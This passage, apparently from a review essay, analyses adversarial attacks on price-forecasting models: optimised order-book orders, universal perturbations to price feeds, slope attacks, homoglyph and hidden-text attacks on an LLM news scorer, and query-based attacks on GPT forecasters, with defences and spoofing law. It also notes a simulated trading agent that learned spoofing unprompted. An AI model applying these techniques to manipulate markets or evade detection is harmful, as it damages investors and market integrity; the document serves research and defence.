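An order also has to stay in the book until a trade fills it. If it enters ten seconds into the window and is never filled, it should appear in the remaining 5,000 snapshots. Altering each snapshot separately could make orders vanish and reappear, so the simulation adds each order to every later snapshot that lists its price. When a trade occurs at that price, the simulation treats the whole order as filled and removes it.

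This bookkeeping has a usable gradient, so the attacker can calculate how one order affects the forecast through all the snapshots that contain it. The perturbation is time-consistent within a window, but the main attack treats each window separately, so attacks on two overlapping windows may require different orders at the same moment.

Orders must be for whole shares, and their total value may not exceed $100,000. Goldblum and colleagues limited capital rather than cost because a limit on cost would have restricted very little. Few orders filled and prices rose about as often as they fell, so the attacker's average loss was under $1 before fees.

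The attack raises the loss by following its gradient for up to 200 steps of random length. It stops once the forecast is wrong or the orders exceed the capital limit. The program then rounds any fraction of a share that is at least 0.05 up to a whole share.

### Three models close to chance

The researchers trained a linear classifier, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) and an LSTM for each of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. The MLPs, which are plain networks with no memory, had four hidden layers of 8,000 units. The LSTMs had three layers of 100 units. The data covered the first hour of trading on 20 days in autumn 2019, with 16 for training and four for testing.

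Clean accuracy was between 34% and 37% for all nine models. The LSTM scored 36.4% on Ford, 35.7% on General Electric and 37.1% on Nvidia. Goldblum and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.5 points and call the differences between models statistically significant. However, their 10,000 test windows come from only four hours of trading, so the windows overlap heavily. Counting only the 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes in four hours would give a standard error of about 1.3 points. The LSTM's lead of 3.1 points over chance on Ford is probably real, but the 0.2-point difference between it and the MLP is too small to distinguish from noise.

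### Random orders and optimised orders

The table shows the results for Ford. The last column gives the share of correct forecasts that the attack overturned, which is the accuracy lost under optimised orders divided by the clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss, random orders | Loss, optimised orders | Correct forecasts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7% | 0.3 points | 18.0 points | 52% |
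| MLP | 36.6% | 3.4 points | 29.3 points | 80% |
| LSTM | 36.4% | 0.9 points | 14.6 points | 40% |

The attacker here knows the correct answer and can see the whole minute of data before placing the first order. An attacker who didn't know the answer would do much less harm, even by changing every one of the LSTM's forecasts. If each changed forecast were equally likely to move to either of the other two classes, half of the wrong forecasts would become right, and accuracy would fall only 4.6 points, to 31.8%.

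The same arithmetic makes the results for random orders hard to interpret. Random orders changed wrong forecasts as well as right ones, and on Nvidia they raised the linear model's accuracy by 3.3 points. If they changed 19% of the LSTM's forecasts on Ford, the gains and losses would nearly cancel, and accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points. The LSTM's forecasts may therefore have changed much more often under random orders than the table suggests.

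Goldblum and colleagues write that random orders "barely impair classification at all", but these models had little accuracy to lose. Under random orders, the MLP scored 33.1% on Ford and the LSTM 33.0% on General Electric, no better than guessing. The random orders were worth over $2 million per attack, at least 20 times the limit on the optimised ones, so choosing the orders clearly helped. Counting the correct forecasts that random orders overturned would measure how much it helped.

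### Evidence of gradient masking

For a more realistic test, the researchers computed a universal perturbation, a fixed set of orders meant to work on many windows, including unseen ones. They computed one version of this targeted attack on the linear model and one on the MLP, then tried both on all three models. They counted a model as fooled when the orders changed its forecast from a correct class other than the target to the target class.

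| Model attacked (Ford) | Fooled by orders from the linear model | Fooled by orders from the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The LSTM was the hardest model to attack through its own gradients but the most vulnerable to orders computed on another model. The gradient attack overturned 40% of its correct forecasts, about the same share as the transferred orders. It should have done far better, because it had access to the model, was tailored to each window and could succeed by producing any wrong class. Against the MLP, the equivalent attack overturned 80% of correct forecasts, while the universal orders succeeded 36.1% of the time.

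*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of object detection, still treats stronger transferred attacks as the main sign of obfuscated gradients.

The length of the window suggests a cause. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that a computation that repeatedly feeds its output back in as input acts like an extremely deep network, in which gradients can vanish. With every forget gate at 0.99, the gradient through the cell state keeps 55% of its size over 60 steps. Over 6,000 steps it shrinks to

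0.99⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁶

The forget gates would have to average 0.9999 to keep 55% over 6,000 steps. The memory itself decays in the same way, as *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) describes. If the gates average 0.99, about a third of the memory is left after 100 steps, or one second of trading. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a well-trained LSTM can keep its memory for several hundred steps, or a few of the 60 seconds here.

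However, vanishing gradients alone are not masking. If the first 50 seconds have no effect on the forecast, a gradient near zero is correct. Orders also carry forward, so an early order still changes the last second of the window, where the gradient passes back through few time steps.

A simpler explanation is that the steps were too short. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, but this attack multiplies the gradient itself by a step length drawn from the same range for every model. If the LSTM's gradients were a hundredth the size of the MLP's, the orders in attacks on it would grow a hundred times more slowly, and many might never reach 0.05 of a share in 200 steps. The successful attacks fit this explanation. Those on the LSTM used $10,340 on average and added less than 0.1% to the shares in the book, compared with $24,055 and 0.4% for those on the MLP. If this is right, an attacker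 could overcome the LSTM's apparent robustness just by taking longer steps.

Another reason for caution is that orders computed on the MLP fooled the linear model slightly more often than orders computed on the linear model itself, even though the linear model has no gates or long chain of steps to spoil its gradients. Goldblum and colleagues do not report universal orders computed on the LSTM, which would be the fairest comparison with the transferred ones.

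The percentages also come from few cases. The MLP's 36.1% matches 123 of 341 windows, so its standard error is about 2.6 points. If the LSTM's sample was similar in size, its 4.4-point lead over the MLP could be chance, though its lead over the linear model could not. The LSTM may also have been undertrained, since it received only 50 weight updates, compared with 3,000 for the MLP.

The LSTM's accuracy is so close to chance that most of its correct forecasts are lucky guesses. The 40.5% fooling rate therefore measures how often the orders move a forecast to the target class, rather than how much skill they destroy. A model forced to predict a fall every time would still be right about a third of the time. Random orders would also move some forecasts to the target class. If they changed 19% of forecasts, roughly half of those would land on the target, giving a fooling rate of 9% or 10% without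 any optimisation.

The conditions also favoured transfer, because both models learned from the same days of Ford data, converted to the same SWA. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks time-series classifiers, notes that transfer depends on how similarly the two models' losses respond to the same input changes. An outsider would not know whether a trading firm uses the SWA.

The orders were small. A penalty on size cut the universal orders computed on the MLP from 3.8% to 0.9% of the shares in the book, while the number of windows fooled fell only from 157 to 123. If Ford's listed prices were a cent apart, adding 0.9% to the book would typically move the SWA by less than 0.1 cents, or about 0.01% of a $9 share. By comparison, Mode and Hoque's budget was probably about 20% of a share price. But the SWA may move very little in ten seconds, and the paper does not give the thresholds that separate its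 classes, so the change may not be small relative to the movements the model classifies.

### Why Nvidia was nearly immune

Optimised orders lowered the Nvidia LSTM's accuracy by 1.6 points, barely more than the 1.2 points for random orders. The MLP's accuracy fell by 8.1 points and the linear model's by 5.2. Goldblum and colleagues attributed this to share price, which was about $180 for Nvidia and $9 for Ford. Nvidia also had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume.

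A limit of $100,000 covers about 11,000 Ford shares but only 555 Nvidia shares. The attacker could add orders at 20 prices in each of the window's 6,000 snapshots, which gives 120,000 possible places. The gradient typically produces tiny additions in many of them, and rounding turns each addition of 0.05 or more into a whole share. On Nvidia, 556 such additions exceed the limit and end the attack. The orders that remain only roughly match the additions computed from the gradient.

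Goldblum and colleagues conclude that forecasts for expensive, thinly traded shares are probably more robust in general. Their result supports the narrower claim that this attack works poorly when orders must be in whole shares. A method that searched directly among whole-share orders might do better. A share split would also allow finer adjustments to orders without changing the company or the network.

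### What a replayed market leaves out

The simulation adds the attacker's orders to a recording of the market, so the other traders' orders don't change in response. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this method market replay and identifies the lack of response as its key weakness. The alternative is to simulate a market with artificial traders who do respond, but it is unclear whether such a market is realistic.

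*Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends replaying recorded market data for small orders, on the assumption that they hardly affect what other traders do next. But even with orders worth less than 1% of the book, the attack matters only if trading programs react to those orders. If they do, their trades will make the market diverge from the recording, so the replay cannot show what happens after a model is fooled.

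The simulation also keeps the correct answer fixed, although any attacking orders still in the book ten seconds later would change the SWA that the model is trying to predict. It leaves out fees, delays and the queue of earlier orders at the same price. The fooled models never trade, so the paper gives no figure for a victim's losses.

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) placed adversarial orders in a simple simulated market, where they hurt some of the participants. Fabre and Challet trained a network on how cryptocurrency prices moved after real orders, so its estimates include other traders' reactions. They estimated that 31% of large orders could have moved the market to a manipulator's advantage, though the people who placed them may not have intended this.

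### The resemblance to spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. Goldblum and colleagues describe spoofing orders as hand-made adversarial perturbations. The orders they optimised gathered at the edges of the book, as in spoofing, although nobody had programmed that pattern. The main difference is that their simulation has no cancellations, and the legal definition of spoofing depends on the intent to cancel.

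The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), guidance from the US futures regulator, applies that ban to futures exchanges and swap-trading platforms. The ban covers intentional spoofing, not reckless trading, and a single order can violate it. For shares such as Ford's, the authorities use older laws against fraud and manipulation. The SEC's *Frank M. Cerisano Jr* (2026), a notice from the US securities regulator, reports a settlement under those laws over alleged spoofing that earned about $1.1 million in four years. The defendant did not admit the allegations. In another case, the SEC alleged spoofing in more than 150 thinly traded securities that represent foreign shares. The defendant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

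Learning programs can learn to spoof without being instructed to deceive. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulated trader whose only goal was to make a profit and that discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. A ban that depends on intent is harder to apply to such a program.

### The Black Tuesday argument

Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, argue that a hostile state or company could set off a stock market crash by misleading forecasting models. The name refers to the crash of 1929. The paper is an argument, with no experiment of its own, and it runs as follows:

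1. Investment firms rely on forecasting models that learn largely from the same public data.
2. An attacker could train a similar model and find small changes in a few share prices that make it predict a steep fall in an index.
3. If the attacker's trades produced those prices in the real market, the firms' models would make the same prediction.
4. The firms would sell, the index would fall, and the fall would confirm the forecast and prompt more selling.

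The third step depends on transfer. Hofweber and colleagues reason that models learn any pattern that helps prediction, however fragile, and that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns. They also assume that the attacker can move several prices to chosen values while others are trading. They concede that an attempt may fail but argue that the attacker, who doesn't need to make a profit, could adjust the plan or try again, since separate small trades would be hard to detect.

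The experiments on price models give limited support for the Black Tuesday attack, which needs many firms' models, with different inputs and horizons, to predict a steep fall at about the same time. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, the best orders transferred from another model steered an LSTM's forecast 40.5% of the time. That result was for one share, ten seconds ahead, with both models trained on the same data. Price forecasters also tend to predict small moves, as Dang-Nhu and colleagues' LSTM did.

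The fourth step depends on how strongly selling feeds on itself. Suppose the first wave of sales lowers the index by d, and every fall of 1% causes further sales that lower it by another k%. If k is below 1, the total fall is

d + kd + k²d + … = d / (1 − k)

With d = 0.5%, the total fall is 1% if k = 0.5 and 5% if k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until something else stops it. The conclusion of Hofweber and colleagues depends on k, which they do not estimate.

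The main reason to expect a low k is that when prices fall without bad news, investors who value companies by their earnings can buy shares cheaply. Hofweber and colleagues consider whether the dip would be brief and reply that nobody would recognise the attack, because the forecasts would come true and the manipulation would be hard to see. Investors might then accept the lower prices as justified. But investors can recognise that a share is cheap without knowing why, so the reply works only if most of them treat the fall itself as evidence that companies are worth less.

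In the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Goldblum and colleagues cite as an example of unstable automated trading, US share prices plunged within minutes. The plunge is evidence that automated selling can feed on itself, but prices recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

Simulations suggest that the effects of manipulation depend on the type of market. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, modelled traders who learn from the order book and can therefore be misled by false orders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity*, found that spoofing earned much less and did much less harm in markets with plenty of willing buyers and sellers. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) placed one LSTM trader among simulated investors who follow the crowd. The LSTM learned to manipulate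 the market by itself, but the manipulation became a repeating cycle only when a trade's effect on the price grew with the square root of its size.

A major index is among the most heavily traded targets an attacker could choose. Hofweber and colleagues expect an attack on a single company's shares to be easier and more likely, partly because the attacker could profit by betting that the share price will fall. Gu and colleagues' reasoning implies that small companies whose shares seldom trade would be the most exposed.

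## Small changes to a price feed

An attacker can also alter the prices a trading program receives without manipulating the market itself. Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, simulated this attack against an LSTM and two other networks that predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Changing the one-minute prices by about 0.02% made the networks predict "increase" for more than 92% of inputs, compared with about half without an attack.

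The attacker could be a dishonest broker, someone who has broken into the broker's systems, or a hacker who intercepts the data on its way from the broker. Intercepting the data affects one trading program, while altering it at the broker could affect every customer.

### Fitting one perturbation to many windows

By the time an attacker has computed a perturbation for the current prices, those prices may be out of date. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker prepares it in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea for images in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They computed one faint pattern for each of six classifiers, and adding that pattern changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of new images.

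Nehemya and colleagues wanted a pattern v that produces the answer "increase" whatever the market does next. They looked for one that satisfies

share of past windows with f(x + v) = "increase" ≥ δ, subject to ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε

The fitting works as follows:

1. Start with v = 0 and split the past windows into batches.
2. If v falls short of δ on a batch, use a targeted version of BIM to find the smallest addition that reaches it.
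3. Add the result to v, and shrink v if it now exceeds ε.
4. Go through the batches again until v reaches δ on the full set or the permitted number of passes runs out.

The attacker doesn't need to know the true outcome, because the target is always the same. The past windows include equal numbers of rises and falls, so v must also keep existing "increase" predictions unchanged. Nehemya and colleagues fitted a separate pattern for each share and network, using 120 windows from 2 to 4 January 2018. Each pattern is therefore universal across time but not across shares.

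### From 25 minutes of prices to 17 features

Each input window holds 25 one-minute records. The program divides them into five groups of five minutes and calculates each group's average price, standard deviation and trend, which is the slope of a line through the five closing prices. The networks receive 17 features: five returns between group averages, five standard deviations, five trends, and the minute and hour. Five averages give only four returns, so the fifth return presumably uses earlier prices. An attacker who alters prices can influence every feature except the minute and hour.

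One of the three networks has two LSTM layers, one is a CNN, and one is a plain network with five hidden layers. Even if the LSTM reads the features one at a time, the gradient passes back through only 17 steps. The LSTM that Goldblum and colleagues attacked through the order book had a window of 6,000 values.

The networks were trained on data from 11 September 2017 to 1 January 2018. The six test sets cover one week each, from 5 January to 15 February 2018, with 100 windows that precede a rise and 100 that precede a fall.

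### What the attack changed

The table shows results for five shares in each price class. The fooling rate is the proportion of inputs that Nehemya and colleagues count as misclassified.

| Share price | Average change | Clean accuracy | "Increase" under attack | Fooling rate, attack | Fooling rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $900 | $0.266 | 66.7% | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
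| $400 to $650 | $0.152 | 68.0% | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
| $100 to $200 | $0.036 | 67.3% | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The fooling rate probably counts the predictions that differ from those the networks made on clean data. It can't be an ordinary error rate, because the networks were wrong about 33% of the time on clean data, and random changes would be very unlikely to lower that to 16%.

If so, we can also use the table to calculate how often the networks predicted "increase" without an attack. Assuming the attack never turned an "increase" into a "decrease", this is the share of "increase" predictions under attack minus the share of predictions that changed, which is 50% in all three price classes. The attack therefore reversed between 79% and 88% of the "decrease" predictions.

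Random changes reversed about one prediction in six, but the reversals went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so the share of "increase" predictions moved by no more than two percentage points. Nehemya and colleagues conclude from this small shift that random changes don't affect the predictions. The reversals show, however, that the networks were sensitive to tiny errors in the feed even without an attacker. The attack's main advantage over random changes was that it pushed the predictions in one direction.

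A change of 0.02% is also sizeable compared with how much a share price moves in a minute. If a share typically moves by 1% over a 390-minute trading day, and each minute's move is independent, it typically moves by 0.05% in a minute. The average changes in the table are about 0.025% of the share price, or half the typical one-minute move.

### Is the clean accuracy believable?

An accuracy of 67% on five-minute price moves would be extraordinary. The same stock would typically move by 0.11% in five minutes. If accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the move, a program with that accuracy would earn about 0.03% per trade, or 2.4% a day before costs. At that rate, an investment would grow almost 400-fold in a year. For comparison, an LSTM strategy in *Deep Learning for Options Trading* (2024) had a hit rate of 55.7%.

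One possible explanation is that the correct answers compare average prices. Nehemya and colleagues describe the target only as the price movement at the end of the next five minutes, but their features use five-minute averages. Suppose a share closes at $100.00, $100.01, $100.02, $100.03 and $100.04 in five successive minutes, for an average of $100.02. If the price then stays at $100.04, the next five-minute average is two cents higher, so a comparison of averages counts as an increase although the price hasn't moved since the forecast.

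This effect could account for the whole result. In a random walk, where future moves are unpredictable, the latest trend would have the same sign as the change in the five-minute average about 68% of the time. The networks scored between 65.6% and 68.3% on the test data. If the target does compare averages, the networks may have learned little more than to follow the latest trend.

We would then learn little about neural networks from the attack, because a simple trend rule would be easy to fool too. Nehemya and colleagues did not test such a rule. On the random walk above, lowering the first two of the last five closes by 0.025% and raising the last two by the same amount would reverse 44% of downward trends. If the reported size is an average over all 25 minutes, the attacker could leave the first 20 unchanged and alter those four closes by about 0.15% each, which would reverse nearly all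 downward trends.

### Sliding the pattern along a live feed

The attacker doesn't need future prices or a new gradient calculation, which makes this attack more practical than most attacks on power and weather data. But a fixed pattern violates Su and colleagues' condition that each timestamp has the same altered value in every window. At 10:25, the newest price receives the 25th change in the pattern. A minute later, that price is 24th in the window and should receive the 24th change instead.

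The only pattern that fits every window changes all the prices by the same percentage. That leaves the returns unchanged and barely affects the trends, so it would not fool the networks. A live feed could carry the useful pattern in one of every 25 consecutive windows, which may be enough to trigger a bad trade. The windows in between would contain parts of the pattern in the wrong positions, and the experiment does not measure how the networks respond to them.

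### Six weeks and a market fall

The attack worked best in the first week and gradually weakened, but its worst result came in the fifth week, from 2 to 8 February 2018. Share prices fell sharply that week, with the S&P 500 down about 4% on 5 February alone. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that a pattern fitted on normal trading is less effective at producing "increase" predictions when prices are falling.

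Higher volatility would have a similar effect in either direction. If prices move four times as much each minute, the evenly spread change of 0.025% reverses only 12% of downward trends instead of 44%. Testing a second pattern aimed at "decrease" would help separate the two explanations. If it also did badly that week, volatility would be the more likely cause.

The gradual decline is a small obstacle for the attacker. Nehemya and colleagues kept the January pattern throughout, but fitting it required only three days of data, so an attacker could refit it every week.

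### Transfer between networks that share their code

The researchers also tried each pattern on the two networks it wasn't computed on. For IBM and Apple shares, the transferred patterns made the networks predict "increase" for 93% to 95% of inputs. Patterns transferred about as well from the LSTM to the other networks as they did in the opposite direction.

All three networks had the same training data and the same 17 features, and Nehemya and colleagues suspect that the shared preprocessing code explains the result. If all three mainly follow the latest trend, a pattern that fools one should fool the others. Transfer was weaker and more variable in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' image tests, where patterns computed on one network fooled another on 39% to 74% of images.

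These results apply best to traders who use the same public code. A firm that calculated its features differently, or used 60 minutes of prices instead of 25, could be much harder to attack, but the experiment does not include such a firm.

### Retraining and detection

The first defence was adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked windows. When 40% of the retraining data was attacked, the share of "increase" predictions under attack fell from over 90% to about 70%, but directional accuracy on clean data also fell, from almost 70% to just under 60%. Guessing would give 50% on both measures, so retraining roughly halved both the attack's success and the networks' advantage over guessing.

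That is a poor trade-off, and the true one may be worse, because the retraining used the attacker's own pattern and Nehemya and colleagues do not report fitting a new pattern to the retrained networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on an image classifier. After they retrained it on ten universal patterns, a newly computed one still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining.

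Nehemya and colleagues conclude that adversarial training doesn't suit this domain, whereas Feng and colleagues reported that using it as a regulariser improved clean accuracy. But Nehemya and colleagues retrained on one fixed pattern, which is a narrow test of the method. If the networks did rely on small trends, any defence that made them ignore such trends would also reduce their accuracy.

The second defence was to detect altered inputs. The researchers trained two detectors on the attacker's pattern, with 10% of the windows altered, which gave them an unrealistic advantage. A nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each window with known examples, failed to find the altered ones. A neural network found more but raised many false alarms, and both detectors got worse over the weeks.

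False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of altered windows and wrongly flags 20% of clean ones. If 10% of windows are altered, 31% of its alarms are correct. If one window in 1,000 is altered, only 0.4% are. Attacking less often can also make detection harder. *INTARG* reports that, on power data, attacks on fewer than 10% of time steps were harder to detect than attacks on every step.

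Reusing one pattern could help the defender detect it, though. Averaging 100 attacked windows would shrink ordinary one-minute moves from 0.05% to 0.005% but leave a repeated change of 0.025% intact, so the change would stand out. The attacker could respond by rotating patterns, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found several very different ones that fooled the same image classifier.

The third and simplest defence is to buy data from several brokers and discard prices that don't match. Nehemya and colleagues warn that this costs money and that unaltered feeds can differ because of errors or timing. The timing problem looks manageable. For a share that typically moves by 0.05% a minute, two feeds would have to be about 15 seconds apart before ordinary price moves produced a typical difference of 0.025%. Comparing feeds also doesn't depend on recognising the pattern, so it could catch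 new attacks. It would fail if the attacker controlled all the feeds. It would also fail if the attacker placed real orders on the exchange, because those orders would affect the prices in every feed.

### Tilting a forecast of daily prices

An attacker who wants people to buy a share may care more about the slope of a forecast than its error. Luszczynski's attacks from November 2025 target that slope directly. The forecaster, N-HiTS, uses 100 days of prices to predict the next 20. It combines plain feed-forward networks that read the series at different sampling rates, and is not an LSTM.

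The General Slope Attack measures the slope m between the first and last points of the forecast. The Least-Squares Slope Attack uses the slope of the best-fitting line through all the points. For an upward or downward target, both reduce

loss = c · exp(−t · d · m)

where t is +1 for an upward target and −1 for a downward one, and c and d are positive constants. With t = +1, a steeper rise lowers the loss. The true future price does not appear in the formula, so the attacker doesn't need to know it to choose a direction.

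Luszczynski trained the model on 360 shares from the S&P 500 and tested it on 72 others, using data from May 2015 to May 2025. Both groups cover the same dates, so the model could learn from the training shares about market-wide moves in the test period. The attacks changed the prices in the first 300 days of each test share by up to 2% of that share's median price. The slopes below cover 200 days of forecasts joined together and appear to be in dollars per day.

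| Attack | Mean absolute error | Slope between end points | Slope of best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.0337 | 0.0222 |
| BIM | 3.38 | 0.0348 | 0.0239 |
| General Slope, up | 2.26 | 0.0676 | 0.0277 |
| General Slope, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.0175 |
| Least-Squares, up | 2.49 | 0.0538 | 0.0496 |
| Least-Squares, down | 2.71 | 0.0156 | −0.0050 |

The General Slope Attack doubled the slope between the end points but raised the error by only 5%. BIM raised the error by 57% and barely changed the slope. A company that monitored only its forecast errors could easily miss an attack on the slope.

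The model also seems more sensitive than a forecast that repeats the last price. The clean errors of $2.15 and 3.82% imply a typical share price of very roughly $56, so the budget is about $1.10. Lowering the first price and raising the last by that amount would add about 0.011 to the slope of the last-price forecast. The General Slope Attack added 0.034 to the slope of the model's forecast, about three times as much.

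All overlapping windows use the same altered price for a given day, so the perturbation is time-consistent. But like the attack of Su and colleagues, it depends on later prices that a live attacker would not have.

Luszczynski trained a CNN to tell altered price series from real ones. Its accuracy was 52% on the General Slope Attack and 56% on the Least-Squares version, compared with 50% for guessing. It also wrongly flagged more than 70% of the real series. Another attack used a generative network to produce realistic fake price histories, but these resembled one another so closely that the detector was 93% accurate.

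Changes to a price series are much harder to detect from the altered series alone than by comparing it with a second source. Daily closing prices are public, so a comparison would make a 2% error obvious. Luszczynski did not try adversarial training and names LSTMs as a target for future work.

### From a wrong forecast to lost profit

A changed prediction costs money only if it changes a trade. In *The Ephemeral Threat*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2025) measured how an attack affected the returns of a complete trading system. The system used an LSTM to predict the next day's prices of 38 shares, and without an attack it gained 25% in a two-year simulation. The attacker had no access to the model and could make one small change to one share's data on one day.

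In *SAMLAF*, a poster about the study, Apruzzese and Rizvani report that over 60% of these changes lowered the final return. In the examples they show, the LSTM's predictions hardly changed, but one different trade altered the money available for later trades and so affected the rest of the simulation. The system still made a profit, so its owners might not have noticed anything wrong.

The share of small changes that lower the final return should be compared with 50%, not zero, because a change that only led the system to make different trades would lower the return about half the time. If the designers chose the system for its good results, a random change would lower the return more often than that, because part of its success was probably luck. The attacker here doesn't choose the best day or direction for the change, so the result is closer to a test of data errors than to an optimised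 attack.

The same researchers later attacked the news instead of the prices. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, combined LSTM price forecasts with a language model that scored headlines for ten large American shares. Over 14 months the combined system gained 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a system using only the LSTM.

One attack replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so the program no longer matched the headline to the company's shares. Doing this to one share's headlines on one day lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The largest drop was 17.7 points, from attacking Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. The same attack on Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the return by 4.6 points. A second attack added hidden negative text to the headlines and lowered the return by an average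 of 3.2 points.

These losses are surprisingly large for a change to one day's news about one share. If almost any such change lowers the system's return by several points, the clean return of 19.2% was probably near the top of what small variations in the data would produce. Deleting headlines at random would show how much of the loss comes from that lucky clean result, but the researchers did not try it.

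## Which findings carry over to prices

The experiments on power, weather and prices used different models, budgets, attackers and measures of harm, so their headline figures cannot be compared directly. The table lists the main figures and converts each budget into typical one-step moves, the amount the series usually changes from one value to the next.

| Study | Data and model | Budget | In one-step moves | Attacker's knowledge | Measured harm |
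|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode and Hoque | Household power, LSTM | 0.2 on scaled inputs, probably about 1 kW | about 2 | model, true outcome | RMSE up 12% to 23% |
| Mode and Hoque | Google share price, LSTM | 0.2 on scaled inputs, probably about $200 | about 20 | model, true outcome | RMSE up 13% to 27% |
| Su and colleagues | Electrical transformer readings, four networks | 10% of each value | not reported | model, future data | squared error up 8% to 14% |
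| Dang-Nhu and colleagues | Household electricity, probabilistic LSTM | relative L2 size of 1.0, or 7.7% an hour if spread evenly | probably below 1 | model | 70% of forecasts at least 20% lower |
| Dang-Nhu and colleagues | S&P 500 shares, probabilistic LSTM | relative L2 size of 0.1, or 0.64% a day if spread evenly | about 0.3 | model | 90% of buy or sell signals set as intended |
| Goldblum and colleagues | Ford order book, LSTM | $100,000 of orders | not reported | model, true outcome | accuracy down 14.6 points |
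| Nehemya and colleagues | One-minute share prices, LSTM and two others | about 0.025% of the price | about 0.5 | model, past prices | "increase" forecasts up from about 50% to about 90% |
| Luszczynski | Daily share prices, N-HiTS | 2% of the median price | about 1.2 | model, later prices | forecast slope doubled, error up 5% |

Some of the conversions are rough. Luszczynski gives a standard deviation of 1.63% for one share's daily returns. The other daily moves, 1% for Google and 2% for the S&P 500 shares, are assumptions. For household power, the conversion uses the LSTM's error on clean data, 0.54 kW, in place of the typical hourly change.

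An attacker with a budget of about 20 typical daily moves raised the error of the Google forecasts by about a quarter, but budgets of less than one typical move could set the direction of most share forecasts. Even Luszczynski's smallest budget, 0.5% or about a third of a day's move, steepened the forecast's slope by 30%. Much of this gap arises because the first result is a change in error, while the others are changes in direction or slope.

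### One shift, several verdicts

Suppose forecast errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and an attack shifts every forecast by Δ. The RMSE becomes √(s² + Δ²) if the attacker doesn't know the outcome and √(s² + 1.6sΔ + Δ²) if the attacker does. The 1.6sΔ term is twice Δ times the average absolute error, which is about 0.8s.

This example applies a shift of 0.2 to two series. The first is a predictable benchmark with a standard deviation of 1 and a forecast error of 0.1. The second is a share's daily returns, which vary by 1.5 percentage points, while forecasts of those returns vary by only 0.1 points.

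| | Benchmark | Daily returns |
|---|---|---|
| Clean RMSE | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| RMSE, outcome unknown to attacker | 0.22 (+124%) | 1.51 (+0.9%) |
| RMSE, outcome known to attacker | 0.29 (+186%) | 1.66 (+11%) |

The attack greatly increases RMSE for the benchmark forecast and barely changes it for the return forecast. But about 95% of the return forecasts lie within 0.2 points of zero, so an attacker who pushes each one towards the opposite sign reverses 95% of the predicted directions. Directional accuracy falls only from 52.1% to 48.5%, because the clean forecasts were right only slightly more often than wrong. An attacker who knows whether each price will rise or fall can cut directional accuracy to less than 3%.

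The effect of the same attacks can also be measured in money. A program that bets a fixed sum each day on the predicted direction earns an average of 0.08% a day on clean forecasts, before costs. It loses 0.06% a day if the attacker reverses forecasts without foresight, and about 1.1% a day if the attacker has foresight.

The difficulty of shifting the forecast by 0.2 points depends on what the model has learned. If a linear forecaster puts weights of equal size on the last 60 daily returns, the attacker has to change every return by 0.39 points, about a quarter of a typical day's move. If all the weights are positive, the model follows a 60-day trend and the changes accumulate, so the attacker must falsify the newest price by about 23% relative to the oldest. If the weights alternate in sign, the model predicts daily reversals, and the attacker only has to move prices up and down by 0.19%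 on alternate days. Falsifying a price feed therefore works much better against fast reversal models than against slow trend models.

### Language models and exchange rates

Few studies run the same attack on both benchmark and financial series. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* does so on five datasets: two sets of electrical transformer readings, traffic in Istanbul, weather, and daily exchange rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. Its forecasters include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which read a series as text and continue it, and TimeGPT, which was trained only on time series. It also tests two ordinary networks, iTransformer and TimesNet, for comparison. Each forecaster predicts 48 values from the previous 96. The language models are now several generations old.

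The attacker can query the model but has no access to its parameters or to future values. The attack has four steps:

1. Request a forecast from the clean window.
2. Add a small random signal to the window and request another forecast.
3. Compare how far the two forecasts are from a target, which is random noise with the window's own mean and standard deviation.
4. Use the difference to estimate a gradient, then change every value by the full budget, 2% of the dataset's mean.

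The printed formulas use one random signal, so step 4 chooses between a random pattern of ups and downs and the same pattern with the ups and downs swapped. On a linear forecaster, the two patterns would move the forecast equally far in opposite directions. The sign in the printed update is probably a misprint, because it moves the forecast away from the target.

The table shows the increase in mean absolute error under the attack and under random noise of the same stated intensity.

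| Forecaster | Transformer readings, noise | Transformer readings, attack | Exchange rates, noise | Exchange rates, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3% | 17% | 23% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 31% |
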